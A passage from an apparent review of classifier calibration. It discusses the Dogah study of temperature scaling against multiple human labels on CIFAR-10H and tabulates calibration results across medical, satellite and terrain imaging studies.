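With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, whereas with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it can fall almost to zero. An ECE of 0.05 on the X-rays is therefore not directly comparable with the same value on ImageNet.

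The results are too narrow to rule out using transformers in medicine. Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned foundation models, many of them transformers, were better calibrated under real medical distribution shifts than networks trained from scratch.

### Images with more than one plausible label

The usual calibration measures assume that each image has one right answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a blurry picture a cat, 40 call it a dog, and the dataset labels it "cat". A network that always gives the majority's answer on such pictures matches every recorded label, so it is calibrated only if its confidence is 1. But its confidence would have to be 0.6 to match the share of people who give that answer.

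Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much this matters. CIFAR-10H provides an average of 51 human answers for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Dogah trained three ResNets, with 18, 50 and 101 layers, and compared two temperatures for each:

1. Fit the ordinary temperature to the recorded labels of held-out images, using cross-entropy.
2. Fit a second temperature to the human answers for half of the test images, using the Brier score.
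3. Apply both to the other half, and compute the Brier score against the human answers.

The second temperature was 1.26 to 1.32 times higher than the ordinary one, so ordinary temperature scaling left the networks too certain by the human standard. The ordinary temperature gave slightly worse Brier scores than the second, by 0.002 for the smallest network and 0.003 for the other two. For the 50-layer network, the scores were 0.139 with the ordinary temperature and 0.136 with the second. Isotonic regression left gaps of the same size.

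Human disagreement may not explain the whole gap. The two temperatures minimise different losses, and the second has an advantage because it minimises the score used in the test. Fitting both with the Brier score would separate the effect of the loss from that of human disagreement. Dogah also concludes that the gap grows with network size, but a difference of 0.001 across three networks, each trained three times, is weak evidence.

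The gap is small here partly because people mostly agree about CIFAR-10 pictures. Dogah found gaps of 0.045 to 0.134 in language tasks chosen for their ambiguity. The gap could also be larger for medical images, because doctors who grade tumours may disagree more often than people who name animals, but the study includes no medical or shifted images. A shift such as blur could also make people less certain, and a network should then lower its confidence even where the recorded label remains correct.

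Repeated labels are expensive when each one takes a specialist's time, and Dogah points out that many clinics in sub-Saharan Africa could not collect them. But where they exist, using them only requires fitting a new temperature, without retraining the network.

### Results by type of image

The table brings together the direction of the error in these studies, what changed it and how the researchers measured it.

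| Images | Study | Direction of error | What changed it | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma patches | Lachaud and colleagues | not measured | larger and more varied patches raised accuracy | accuracy |
| Ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images | Hekler and colleagues | not reported | temperature scaling lowered the error; corruption raised it on skin images | ECE, equal-mass bins |
| Tissue patches, frozen encoders | Koyun | mostly underconfident on familiar data | source temperatures did harm when transfer failed | ECE; for two classes, based on the probability of the positive class |
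| Satellite scenes, frozen encoders | Lehmann and colleagues | overconfident under corruption | larger error with satellite pretraining; almost no change with temperature scaling | ECE and signed gap |
| Terrain patches, BCPNN | Argüello Ron and colleagues | overconfident in simulation and reality | temperature scaling removed most of the error | ECE |
| Terrain pixels, YOLO | Argüello Ron and colleagues | severely underconfident on real images after scaling | a temperature fitted in simulation | ECE on labelled pixels only |
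| Small photographs with many human labels | Dogah | too certain compared with people | a temperature about 1.3 times higher | Brier score against human answers |
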